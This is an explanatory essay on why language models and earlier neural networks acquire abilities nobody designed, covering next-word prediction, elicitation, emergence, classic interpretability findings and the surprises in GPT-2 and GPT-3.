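# Capabilities discovered after training instead of designed in advance

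## What it means to discover a capability after training

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, continue or answer text. Their developers choose a network design, gather a very large body of text and set a training objective. After training, they test the model to learn whether it can translate Hindi, repair a spreadsheet formula or find a security hole in a web server. Developers discover some abilities in their own tests, but users come across others only after release. People deciding whether to release or regulate a model therefore have only a partial list of what it can do.

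Before writing conventional software such as a payroll program, developers list the functions it needs: calculating gross pay from hours, applying the tax table, adding overtime and printing the payslip. They then write a routine for each one. The program may have bugs that go unnoticed for a long time, but it won't turn out to have an unrelated ability, such as translating French. Anyone who wants to know what the program does can start from the list.

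No such list exists for a language model. The developer specifies an architecture (the arrangement of arithmetic that turns input into output), the training data and the quantity that training should reduce. The architecture contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out in an explainer on emergent abilities that nobody enters facts such as "apples grow on trees", or the rule that the verb "bring" needs an object. Trained models learn these anyway.

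### From predicting words to doing tasks

In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for". The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, with "all" getting 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The training text already contains the correct next token, so nobody has to mark the answer by hand.

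The mark itself is the loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If that word was "all", the loss at this position is −ln 0.44, about 0.82. If it was "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, about 2.53. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out how to shift each parameter so that the right word becomes a little more probable, and the process moves on one word. Over a stretch of $T$ predictions, the quantity to reduce is the average

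$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p(w_{t+1} \mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

where $w_1,\dots,w_t$ are the words so far. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction* boils the routine down to guessing, checking and updating.

The formula has no term for arithmetic, geography or French. But the training text contains many sentences like "The square root of 4 is 2", one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, and a model whose parameters encode some arithmetic will reach a lower loss on them than one whose parameters do not. Jason Wei, in *Six intuitions about large language models*, describes next-word prediction on enough data as learning a great many tasks at once. Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, calls the process indirect acquisition. For instance, predicting what a character in a story will say next is easier if the model separates what has happened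 from what the character knows, so training favours parameters that make this distinction. Nolfi adds that training is less likely to produce a skill the more remote it is from the prediction task, and he still finds the more complex skills surprising. His account explains why unplanned skills should appear, but it does not provide a list of them.

A pre-trained model only continues text, so a user who wants it to perform a task has to phrase the task as text to continue, called a prompt. Jurafsky and Martin give the model the prompt "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. This lets the model serve as a sentiment classifier, though nobody designed it as one. A user can also include a few worked examples of the task in the prompt, which is called few-shot prompting and doesn't change the model's parameters.

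Most models the public uses have also gone through post-training. Developers adapt the pre-trained model with further examples (fine-tuning) or by rewarding preferred answers (reinforcement learning), mainly so that it follows instructions and gives fewer harmful replies. They choose these examples with particular uses in mind, which makes a post-trained model a little more like the payroll program. But users ask for far more than the examples cover.

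### What counts as a capability

Researchers have no agreed definition of "capability". *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers usually infer a capability from success on tasks that supposedly require it, and calls for clearer concepts for distinguishing complete absence, partial presence and robust presence. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a strict rule under which a model has a capability if its average score across a range of questions and prompts stays significantly above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording.

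That standard makes sense for a product, where a skill that appears under one phrasing in fifty is of little use. It works less well for questions of safety and discovery, because an attacker may find that one phrasing. For those questions, it is better to define a capability as a task that a model can complete under some feasible way of using it, whether or not anyone has tried that way. Only this broader definition allows for capabilities that nobody has seen.

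The word "feasible" matters here because with unlimited retraining one could teach a large network almost anything. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering (intervening on the model's internal activity) can bring out, from absent ones, which need explicit training. In practice the distinction is less clear, because a little fine-tuning may expose an existing skill or teach a new one, and the two can look alike from outside. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, whether by prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training.

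### Three kinds of ignorance

Nobody can say before training which abilities a model will have. Developers can forecast its average loss fairly well from model size, data and computing power, using fitted formulas called scaling laws, but they cannot infer from that forecast which tasks the model will manage. Nolfi distinguishes predicting what a model of a given size will be able to do from predicting the full range of possible abilities. He thinks that range is limited, because human abilities suffice to comprehend human writing. A model that learns only by predicting such writing should therefore not develop abilities unknown to humans, even if it outperforms people at familiar ones. He contrasts this with learning by trial and error, as in AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. There, the range of solutions may have no such limit. Language models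 now also learn by trial and error, through reinforcement learning, and his argument applies less to them the more of this training they get.

After training, a model's parameters determine how probable each continuation of any prompt is, but nobody knows everything the model can do. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined the term "foundation model" for a model that learns from broad data and can serve as the base for many uses. They wrote that the field lacked a clear understanding of what such models "are even capable of". Reading the parameters helps little because they look like billions of arbitrary numbers. Testing every prompt is impossible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ different prompts of just twenty tokens. People therefore test only what occurs to them, and abilities that nobody thinks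 to test for remain unknown.

Testing leaves doubt even about abilities that somebody thought to look for. A model that passes a fair test has the ability, but a model that fails may still have it.

### Why a failed test proves little

The best-known statement of this asymmetry comes from the essayist Gwern Branwen, who was experimenting in mid-2020 with GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model. He reminded other users that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence" (quoted in a MetaFilter thread, *The GPT-3 in Your MFA*, 18 July 2020). Sampling here means drawing words from the model's probabilities to produce text. Branwen added that in the great majority of cases where GPT-3 had "failed" him, he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked.

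It is easier to show that a model has a capability than that it lacks one, because a model has a capability if at least one feasible way of using the model succeeds. One real success is enough to show that the capability exists. To show that it is absent, a tester would have to show that every feasible way fails, and testers try only a tiny fraction of them.

In CSET's account of next-word prediction, a purely pre-trained model given the line "Now I will write a Python function to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit" continues with working code, because code tends to follow such a line. If asked politely to write the function, the same model will probably produce nothing useful. A tester who tried only the polite request would conclude that the model cannot program. Arram Sabeti, another early user of GPT-3, made the same point in *GPT-3* (2020), a post on his site arr.am, where he wrote that a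 failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work". To show how much wording mattered, he had the model write story openings from four slightly different prompts, five times each.

Settings matter too, and repeating the test may not help. A commenter in the discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* pointed out that at temperature zero the software always picks the most probable next word, so the same prompt always gives the same answer. If that answer is wrong, it will be wrong in a thousand repetitions, even when drawing several varied answers and ranking them would almost always find the right one. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, this setting prints "all" on every run. If the right word were "the", which has a probability of 0.33, it would never appear, although ten random draws would include it at least once about 98% of the time.

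Something then has to pick the right draw out of the ten, and even a right answer doesn't prove that the model has the capability. A model that guesses among four options scores 25% on average. The answer may also have appeared word for word in the training data, or the tester may have put most of it into the prompt. Success counts as evidence when the model beats chance and succeeds again on new examples of the task. A single failure is also weak evidence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable generation, ambiguous wording and errors in the software that reads the answer as reasons why a model may miss an item, and recommends judging models on groups of similar items.

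Failure to elicit a capability is evidence that a model lacks it, but not proof. If every failure could be blamed on the prompt, claims about what models can do would be impossible to refute. A capability is much more likely to be absent if skilled people have failed to elicit it in a hundred varied attempts than if one careless prompt has failed. CSET gives the example of a red teamer (someone who attacks a system to expose its weaknesses) who cannot find by hand a prompt that gets past a model's refusals, though a search algorithm may still find one. The remaining doubt matters a great deal if the capability is helping with a weapon, and hardly at all if it is a convenience feature.

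### Two senses of "emergence"

Writers often call unplanned abilities emergent, and CSET separates two meanings of the word. The broader one, from the study of complex systems, covers any behaviour of a whole that is hard to work out from its parts, such as that of an ant colony or a market price. A car's behaviour is not emergent in this sense, because engineers can more or less explain it part by part. Everything a neural network learns is, because people design only its basic structure and its training algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues use the word in nearly the same way, for behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed", and they describe how training has come to produce more of what a system does. In the machine learning of the 1990s, training produced the rule for performing a task. In deep learning, from about 2010, it also produced the features of the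 input that the rule relies on, and in foundation models it produces whole functions.

The narrow sense became common after "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models", a 2022 paper mainly by researchers then at Google, defined an emergent ability as one absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. CSET adds that the paper's argument also depends on the ability appearing suddenly and unpredictably as models grow. Other researchers dispute that abilities appear this way. The dispute matters for forecasting but doesn't affect the broad sense, because an ability that improves smoothly with size is still one that nobody designed, and it can go unnoticed until somebody tests for it. An ability that appears suddenly may be found as soon as training ends if somebody has the right test ready.

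Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023) argue in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* that emergent behaviours in language models "are discovered, not designed". Their main example is copying. A program that summarises news has to repeat names from the article, including names that were not in its training data. In 2017 See and colleagues built this ability into a pointer-generator model, a network with a special mechanism for copying words from the input. The Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, was designed to make better use of chips that do many calculations at once. It drops the word-by-word memory of older networks and lets the computation at each position draw on any earlier position in the text. Copying emerged as a side effect, which Al-Rfou and colleagues observed in 2019 in Transformers trained only to predict text.

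Copying is a good example, although the Transformer's designers did make it easy, without aiming to, by letting every position draw on the earlier ones. The Transformer cannot be the whole cause, because Holtzman and colleagues also cite copying in LSTMs, an older design with word-by-word memory. Copying still differs from what the payroll program does, because nobody wrote a copying routine in either architecture. Designers can also plan for a capability that does not reliably appear. Holtzman and colleagues point to several architectures that researchers built to exploit very long texts but that often make no use of the distant passages.

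Cases like this one can be compared by asking what was unknown, to whom, for how long, and what revealed it. In the case of copying, the unknown fact was that training a Transformer only to predict text would give it a skill that others had engineered by hand. Judging by the published record, the field at large was unaware of this, probably including the architecture's designers. About two years passed between the 2017 Transformer paper and the 2019 observation, though someone may well have noticed earlier without writing it up. People discovered the skill by looking at the text that the models produced. The question of who was unaware is the easiest to skip, but it has practical consequences, because a law can oblige a developer to disclose an ability it has found, while somebody has to keep testing for abilities that nobody has found.

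## Structure nobody planned in neural networks before large language models

Al-Rfou and colleagues noticed copying in the text that their Transformers produced. Most earlier networks produced only a label or a reconstructed picture, so researchers who wanted to know what else training had created had to look inside the network. A neural network consists of units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from other units by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a single number called its activation. Hidden units sit between the input and the output. The training data specify the inputs and the desired outputs, but not what the hidden units should respond to.

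Between 1986 and 2017, researchers reported several hidden units, or patterns across units, that matched human concepts nobody had built into the network. Five of these findings became standard examples. Each is partly right but weaker than the version people usually repeat.

### Family trees

*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) used two family trees of the same shape, one with twelve English people and one with twelve Italians. Twelve relations (father, aunt, nephew and so on) yield 104 facts, such as who Colin's aunts are. The network took a person and a relation as input and had to activate the output unit for the right relative. Hinton deliberately gave each person a separate input unit, making every pair of people equally alike, so that the input held no hint about which features might help.

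The signal from the 24 person units had to pass through just six hidden units before it met the signal for the relation. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts, going through them 1,500 times. He used back-propagation, which *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) presented the same year. He then drew the weights leading into the six units as black and white rectangles and looked for patterns.

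The first unit separated the English from the Italians. Most of the others ignored nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same position got similar codes. The second unit encoded generation, with the middle generation at an intermediate activation, and the sixth encoded the branch of the family. Nationality, generation and branch never appeared in the facts. No unit encoded the person's sex, although someone designing the features by hand would probably have started with it. This surprised Hinton at first, but he explained that the relation already determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is a woman), so the sex of the first person adds nothing.

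The evidence is thin in places. Hinton tested the network on the four facts he had held back and ran the whole procedure twice, getting four right the first time and three the second. He also shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update to make the weights easier to read, so their tidy pattern is partly due to this step, though the network reached negligible error without it. But memorizing which people go together would have hurt the network on the held-back facts, because it had seen each of those people only with other answers. And since everything about the first person had to pass through the six units, any distinction that the later layers made between people had to be present there. Hinton gave the network so few units so that it would develop features of some kind, but he did not choose which ones.

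### Faces and cats

A quarter century later, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, tested whether a network could develop a face detector without being told which images contained faces. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained an autoencoder, a network that turns an image into an internal code and then rebuilds the image from that code. Training minimized the error in the rebuilt image plus a penalty on activity in the code. The network had a billion adjustable weights, and training took three days on 1,000 machines.

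The team looked for a face unit by feeding the trained network 37,000 labelled images, of which 13,026 showed faces. They tried 20 cut-off points for each unit and recorded the best accuracy. The best unit sorted 81.7% of the images correctly. Answering "no face" every time would score 64.8%, so the unit roughly halved the errors. They then did the same for cats, because cats are common on YouTube. The best cat unit reached about 75%, against the same 64.8% baseline.

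The researchers didn't use labels in training, but they needed labelled cats to identify the cat unit and set its cut-off. They also used the same images to choose the unit and to score it, which inflates the best score in any large search. Their controls limit how much this matters. The same search in a network with random, untrained weights found a best unit that scored 67.0% for faces and 66.0% for cats, only a point or two above always giving the same answer. For faces, the best of 100,000 image patches used as simple templates reached 74.0%. When the team retrained the network without any images in which standard software detected a face, the best face unit fell to 72.5%. Most of the face unit's advantage therefore came from training on images that contained faces.

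The popular version tends to merge this result with a second one. Le and colleagues later trained the network on the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and reached 15.8% accuracy over 22,000 categories, where the best earlier result was 9.3%. The same network reached 13.6% without the unlabelled stage, so most of the gain came from its architecture and size, and the unlabelled training added about two points.

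The search was also limited to faces, cats and human bodies, for which Le and colleagues could assemble labelled images. They would not have noticed a unit that responded to steering wheels or subtitles.

### King minus man plus woman

A word vector is a list of a few hundred numbers that a network adjusts for each word as it learns to predict words from their neighbours. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, trained word vectors in two ways on about 6 billion words of Google News. One network predicted a word from the four words before and the four after. The other, called skip-gram, predicted the words around a given word. As expected, words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

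People had not expected the differences between vectors to carry meaning too. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013), by Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, reported this first, for vectors taken from the input layer of an earlier language model. It found that the difference between a male word and its female counterpart is roughly the same across pairs, so king − man + woman lands very close to queen. By the time of the Google paper, this was no longer an accident, because Mikolov and colleagues were choosing between architectures by how well they preserved such differences, although the training objective still contained nothing about analogies.

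The method is easiest to follow with small invented vectors. Let man be (1, 1, 6), woman (1, 3, 8) and king (8, 1, 3). Then

$$\text{king} - \text{man} + \text{woman} = (8-1+1,\; 1-1+3,\; 3-6+8) = (8, 3, 5).$$

No word has exactly the vector (8, 3, 5), so the program looks for the word whose vector is closest to it in direction. It measures this with the cosine, $\cos(v,w) = \frac{v\cdot w}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}$, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

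| Word | Invented vector | Cosine with (8, 3, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| king | (8, 1, 3) | 0.96 |
| queen | (6, 4, 2) | 0.94 |
| man | (1, 1, 6) | 0.67 |
| woman | (1, 3, 8) | 0.67 |
| apple | (0, 6, 2) | 0.45 |

Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "king". The program returns "queen" because it excludes the question's three words from its search, a rule Mikolov and colleagues mention in a parenthesis. With that rule, and counting only exact matches, their best vectors answered 65.6% of 19,544 questions correctly. The wrong answers in the paper include "plutonium" where the question called for the chemical symbol for uranium.

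When real word vectors are used to solve analogies, the word nearest to the result is usually one of the words in the question. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, allowed those words as answers. For a question of the form "man is to woman as king is to what?", the nearest word was the third one (here, king) in 93% of cases and the second (woman) in another 5%. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, ran the same check on the widely used Google News vectors, and accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.21.

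The rule against returning words from the question has also misled people about social bias. Researchers had often cited "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" as proof of prejudice in the vectors, but the standard software could not have returned "doctor". When Nissim and colleagues removed the restriction, the result was "doctor". They think word vectors do contain human biases, and object only to this way of showing them.

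A little algebra shows why king tends to win. Suppose all vectors have length 1, and write $m, w, k, q$ for man, woman, king and queen. Queen beats king only if $(q-k)\cdot(k+w-m) > 0$. For vectors of length 1, $(q-k)\cdot k = -\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert q-k\rVert^2$, so the condition becomes

$$\cos\theta > \frac{\lVert q-k\rVert}{2\,\lVert w-m\rVert},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the step from man to woman and the step from king to queen. If the two steps are equally long, they must point within 60 degrees of each other. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) finds that the steps in real vectors usually aren't similar enough for this, and that the trouble does not come from the steps being too short. It adds that the failure doesn't settle whether the vectors contain regularities.

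Linzen's other tests partly settle this. He compared the full arithmetic with a method that ignores the first two words and returns the nearest neighbour of the third. On plurals this simpler method scored 0.70, because "bananas" is already close to "banana". Across all fourteen categories, though, the full arithmetic scored 0.60 in one of his sets of vectors, 0.36 more than the simpler method. Some relations therefore correspond roughly to a common direction, though others hardly do. Scores also depended on which way a relation was tested. Going from well-known capitals to their countries scored 0.90, but going from the countries to their capitals scored only 0.53.

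Mikolov and colleagues also ran their test on word vectors that other groups had already published. Using these vectors produced correct answers to between 2% and 12% of the questions, which is poor, though random guessing from so large a vocabulary would score almost nothing. Part of that score may be the plural effect, but the published vectors probably already had some faint regularity that anyone could have found by subtracting one word's vector from another's.

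### Objects in a network that names scenes

With the autoencoder, researchers had to guess which concepts to look for. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) avoided this by asking people to identify the concepts without giving them a list. They trained a convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies the same small filters all over an image, on 2.4 million photographs. Each photograph was labelled with one of 205 scene types, such as bedroom, art gallery or bookstore, but not with the objects in it.

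For each unit in a network, "Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs" collected the 60 images that activated the unit most and cut out the part of each image it responded to. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, described what the 60 had in common and marked the ones that did not fit. In a late layer of 256 units, many turned out to respond to a particular kind of object. Fifteen detected buildings, six detected lamps, each responding most to a different type, and nine detected people at different sizes or in different activities.

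Zhou and colleagues found that the number of units per object correlated more strongly with how useful the object is for telling scene types apart (0.84) than with how often it occurs in a separate set of fully annotated scenes (0.54). In Hinton's network, too, training had kept the distinctions that helped and left out the sex of the person asked about.

They also tested whether objects affected the classification. They took correctly classified pictures and repeatedly removed the segment whose loss lowered the network's score least, stopping just before the classification failed. The bed remained in 87% of bedroom pictures, but the wall in only 28%. The bookcase remained in 96% of bookstore pictures. Beds in the picture therefore matter to the classification "bedroom", but the experiment doesn't show that the classification depends on the particular unit the workers labelled "bed".

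Of the 256 units, 115 did not detect objects, and Zhou and colleagues could not rule out that the network also relied on textures or parts. Each unit's name is based on the 60 images that activated it most strongly, so it may not describe what the unit does at moderate activations. The training used no object labels, but the scene labels carried information about objects, because people call a room a bedroom largely on account of the bed. Still, individual units could locate lamps even though no label named them or marked their position in the image.

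### One unit for sentiment

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever of OpenAI trained a network to predict the next byte (for English text, in effect the next character) of 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network read each review one character at a time and kept a running summary in 4,096 units. Training took about a month on four graphics processors. OpenAI later extended this approach in GPT-2.

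They then tested this summary with a standard method. They fed labelled reviews through the network and fitted a simple classifier, which gives each of the 4,096 units a weight and predicts "positive" or "negative" from the weighted total. The version they used pushes the weights of unhelpful units towards zero, and one of the remaining units stood out. On film reviews from the website IMDB, a cut-off on that unit alone classified 92.30% correctly, compared with 92.88% for the classifier using all 4,096 units.

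The researchers had set out to learn a representation of sentiment and chose product reviews for that reason. They did not expect it to be concentrated in one unit, and they call the cause an open question. They suggest that sentiment helps a great deal in predicting how a review continues. After three angry sentences, for example, "waste of money" is more likely than "highly recommended". The network's skill also depended on the data. It did well on short film reviews but poorly at judging whether two image captions meant the same thing, and on Yelp reviews of businesses it hardly improved after the first ten or so labelled examples.

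To go beyond correlation, Radford and colleagues had the network write reviews while they held the sentiment unit at 1 or −1. It wrote praise at 1 ("Best hammock ever!") and complaints at −1, though the complaints included an occasional positive sentence. They attributed this to the training set, which had five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The ten random samples they print make the direction of the effect clear, but its size is hard to judge because they give no success rate.

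### Whether the network uses what it encodes

A unit can track a concept while having little effect on the network's output. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, separates methods that find units encoding a concept from methods that measure how much those units matter. The main method of the second kind is ablation, which fixes a unit's activation at zero or another constant and checks what the network then does worse.

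In ablation experiments, Morcos and three colleagues removed units from image classifiers to test whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that they do not. In networks for one set of small images, the more selective units mattered somewhat less, with a correlation of −0.43 that came mostly from the early layers. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied that accuracy averaged over all classes hides the damage, since removing a single unit can cause a very large drop on a few classes. Both findings can be true, because losing the only good bed detector would ruin accuracy on bedrooms but barely affect it on 204 other scene types.

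Removing units one at a time can also mislead when two units carry the same information. Removing either one changes little, so the experimenter may wrongly conclude that neither matters. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) gives this as one reason why such studies conflict. A null result from removing one unit is therefore weak evidence that the unit doesn't matter, just as a single failed prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability.

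According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the sentiment unit has minimal impact on the network's ability to detect and label sentiment, yet holding it at a fixed value is enough to make the network's text more positive or negative. The network can probably classify sentiment without the unit because other units hold the same information. The small gap between 92.30% and 92.88% shows that the other 4,095 units add little once the sentiment unit is known, which would also be true if they held a second copy. The gap therefore doesn't support the conclusion Radford and colleagues drew from it, that nearly all the network's information about sentiment sat in that one unit. "The sentiment neuron" is a fair name for a good place to read or change sentiment, but it is misleading if it suggests that sentiment is stored only there.

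### Finding a representation and finding a task

Le and colleagues' autoencoder responds to a photograph of a cat by outputting an approximate copy, with nothing to indicate that it shows a cat. To get a cat detector, a person has to choose the right unit and set a cut-off, using pictures already known to show cats. This takes little effort, so on the broad definition of a capability the network could detect cats, at about 75% accuracy. But whoever reads the unit does part of the work. Even more of the work is done outside the network with word vectors. A separate program does the subtraction, searches the vocabulary and discards the input words, and discarding those words alone accounts for the difference between 0.21 and 0.74.

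The two kinds of discovery also need different evidence. Researchers who claim to have found a representation have to show that it came from training and not from their search for it, as Le and colleagues did with their untrained network. Researchers must also show that the network uses the representation, which remains hard. To show that a system can perform a task, they need only enough correct outputs on new examples, and don't have to know what any unit does. Hinton's test on held-back facts provided this second kind of evidence, which didn't depend on his drawings of the weights.

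Discovering structure also differs from discovering a task in the access involved. In all five cases, the people who reported the structure had the network's weights or activations, and in most cases they had trained the network themselves and examined it in the same project. Anyone who can give a system an input and read its output can discover a task it performs, including people who did not build it and may try things its builders never considered.

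## Abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 found by their makers and users

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a Transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the next token in text from web pages. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) reported how well it translated, summarised and answered questions, though OpenAI had not trained it for any of these tasks.

GPT-2's makers had reason to expect it to do some tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, because web pages contain many accidental demonstrations of tasks. In one sentence from the training text, a man says he hates the word "perfume" but finds the French word "parfum" somewhat better. A model that can translate "perfume" into French will predict "parfum" in that sentence better than a model that can't.

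### How a next-word predictor can do a task

A program built only for translation estimates $p(\text{output}\mid\text{input})$, the probability of a French sentence given an English one. A program that handles many tasks also needs to be told which one the user wants, so it has to estimate

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{input},\text{task}).$$

Engineers had often given a network separate parts for separate tasks, but text can also specify the task. For example, a single sequence can contain the words "translate to french", an English sentence and its French translation.

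The usual way to train a translator on such sequences is to reduce the loss on only the French tokens. Pre-training reduces the loss on every token, including the French ones, so a model that predicted all tokens as well as possible would also be the best possible translator. Real training may fall far short of that ideal. In a preliminary trial with tidy sequences of this kind, Radford and colleagues found that large enough models learned several tasks, but much more slowly than with ordinary task training.

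Because web pages are messy, "Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", the 2019 paper that introduced GPT-2, could only speculate that a large enough model would begin to infer and perform the tasks demonstrated in its training text. An accidental finding from 2018 had encouraged this idea. Liu and colleagues trained a model to write Wikipedia articles and noticed that it also learned to translate names between languages.

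### Weak results from GPT-2

To get GPT-2 to summarize a news article, Radford and colleagues put "TL;DR:" after it. This stands for "too long; didn't read", and people often write it before a summary online. GPT-2's output looked like a summary but often got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash. On ROUGE, a score based on word overlap with a reference summary, GPT-2 averaged 21.4 with "TL;DR:" and 15.0 without it, so the hint clearly changed what the model did. But three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0, almost as high as GPT-2's summaries.

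To test translation, GPT-2's makers gave it example pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence", followed by a new English sentence and an equals sign. They scored the output with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures overlap with human translations. GPT-2 scored 5 from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. It scored 11.5 from French into English, compared with 33.5 for the best system trained without translated sentence pairs.

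Even these low translation scores surprised the researchers, because they had deliberately removed non-English pages from the training text. When they checked, they found that their filter had left only about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text, or one part in 4,000.

GPT-2 also correctly answered 4.1% of the questions in a set of real search queries, while the smallest of the four models answered at most 1%. Radford and colleagues judged this kind of performance far from usable in practice. OpenAI at first released only the smallest model, so outsiders could not yet look for abilities in the largest one.

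### Few-shot prompting with GPT-3

GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested it with an instruction alone (zero-shot), with one worked example (one-shot), and with as many examples as would fit in the prompt, usually 10 to 100 (few-shot). They also invented some tasks that the training text was unlikely to contain. In one, the model has to restore a word after someone has moved letters from its end to its beginning. Here is a short few-shot prompt for this task, with their own example in the first line and made-up ones after it:

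```
lyinevitab = inevitably
dengar = garden
owwind = window
etmark =
```

The right continuation is "market". In the actual test, the prompt contained 100 solved examples.

The prompt does not change any of the model's 175 billion parameters, whereas fine-tuning on the same examples would. Instead, the solved lines in the prompt affect how probable each next token is. After "etmark =" alone, almost anything could follow, such as a number in a line of code. If three solved lines come first, a single English word made of those letters is far more likely. Brown and colleagues call this effect in-context learning. The model retains nothing from the exercise when the next user enters a different prompt.

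The benefit of examples varied a great deal between tasks:

| Task | No example | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring words with cycled letters | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Answering factual questions (WebQuestions) | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |
| Predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| Translating French into English (BLEU) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
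| Restoring words spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The word "learning" fits some of these rows but is doubtful for others. The translation prompts contained at most 64 sentence pairs, far too few to teach French. The model had learned French in training, and the examples must mainly have shown it what the user wanted. On the cycled-letters task, it could do almost nothing until it saw examples, which Brown and colleagues take as a sign that it learned the task from the prompt. But they can't rule out that the training text contained something similar, and they use "in-context learning" whether the model learns a task from the prompt or recognizes it from training.

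On the LAMBADA test, GPT-2 often gave a word that could come next but could not end the sentence. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises, with the answer after an arrow, to show that exactly one word was missing. GPT-3 did worse with one example than with none, and a tester who stopped there could have wrongly dropped the format. With several examples, it beat the previous best result by 18 points. Brown and colleagues suspect that the model needs a few examples to recognise the pattern.

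Other failures were more persistent. On a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than chance. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings, but none produced a good score.

### What OpenAI expected and what it didn't

Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, writes that people apparently discovered GPT-3's few-shot learning "on practical tasks" only after training. This is hard to reconcile with the GPT-3 paper. Brown and colleagues write that they knew loss falls smoothly as models grow, thought it plausible that in-context learning would improve as strongly, and trained GPT-3 to test this.

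The GPT-2 paper already describes putting example translations and example answers into the prompt. This earlier record is useful because a paper written after an experiment can make the plan look neater than it was. In the conference version of the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues point out that the GPT-2 tests were called "zero-shot" but were really one-shot or few-shot. So OpenAI had seen few-shot prompting work, though badly, more than a year before it published GPT-3. Dario Amodei, who helped lead the research on both models, later told the investment firm a16z that GPT-2's ability to translate a sixth sentence after five examples "was crazy to us", even though the translation was terrible. He and his colleagues took it as a reason to build a bigger model.

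Bowman's claim is still partly right because he limited it to "practical tasks". Few-shot prompting gave no practical results with GPT-2, and nobody could tell beforehand whether it would with a larger model, or on which tasks. GPT-3 answered 71.2% of the questions in one trivia set, more than models fine-tuned to answer such questions from memory. It could also do three-digit addition, which the next smaller version mostly could not, but it could not tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI expected few-shot learning to get better, but found out what it was good for only by testing. Bowman compares training a new model to buying a mystery box, because the developer can be fairly confident of getting valuable new capabilities but not of which ones.

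Programming was a clearer surprise. Amodei told a16z that GPT-3's ability to write simple Python programs was what really surprised him. He said much of that code could have been memorised, but the model could also write programs for new situations that would not be found anywhere on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. OpenAI had made no effort to collect code, and he estimated that Python made up perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the scraped data. He was speaking from memory years later and gave no test results, but his account fits the GPT-3 paper, where none of the nine groups of tests is about programming.

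### Amodei's million people

OpenAI's staff noticed the Python ability themselves, but they learned of a related one from a user. Amodei, who had by then left OpenAI and co-founded its competitor Anthropic, described this at a conference on generative AI on 14 February 2023. *Microsoft's AI chatbot is going off the rails* (De Vynck, Lerman and Tiku, 2023), a Washington Post article mostly about the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, reported his account three days later. The Connecticut newspaper The Day reprinted the article as *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*.

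By Amodei's account in The Washington Post, OpenAI found during GPT-3's training that the model could speak Italian and write Python, abilities the company had not anticipated. After the release, OpenAI learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could also make websites in JavaScript. Amodei concluded that a developer has to deploy a model "to a million people" before discovering some of the things it can do.

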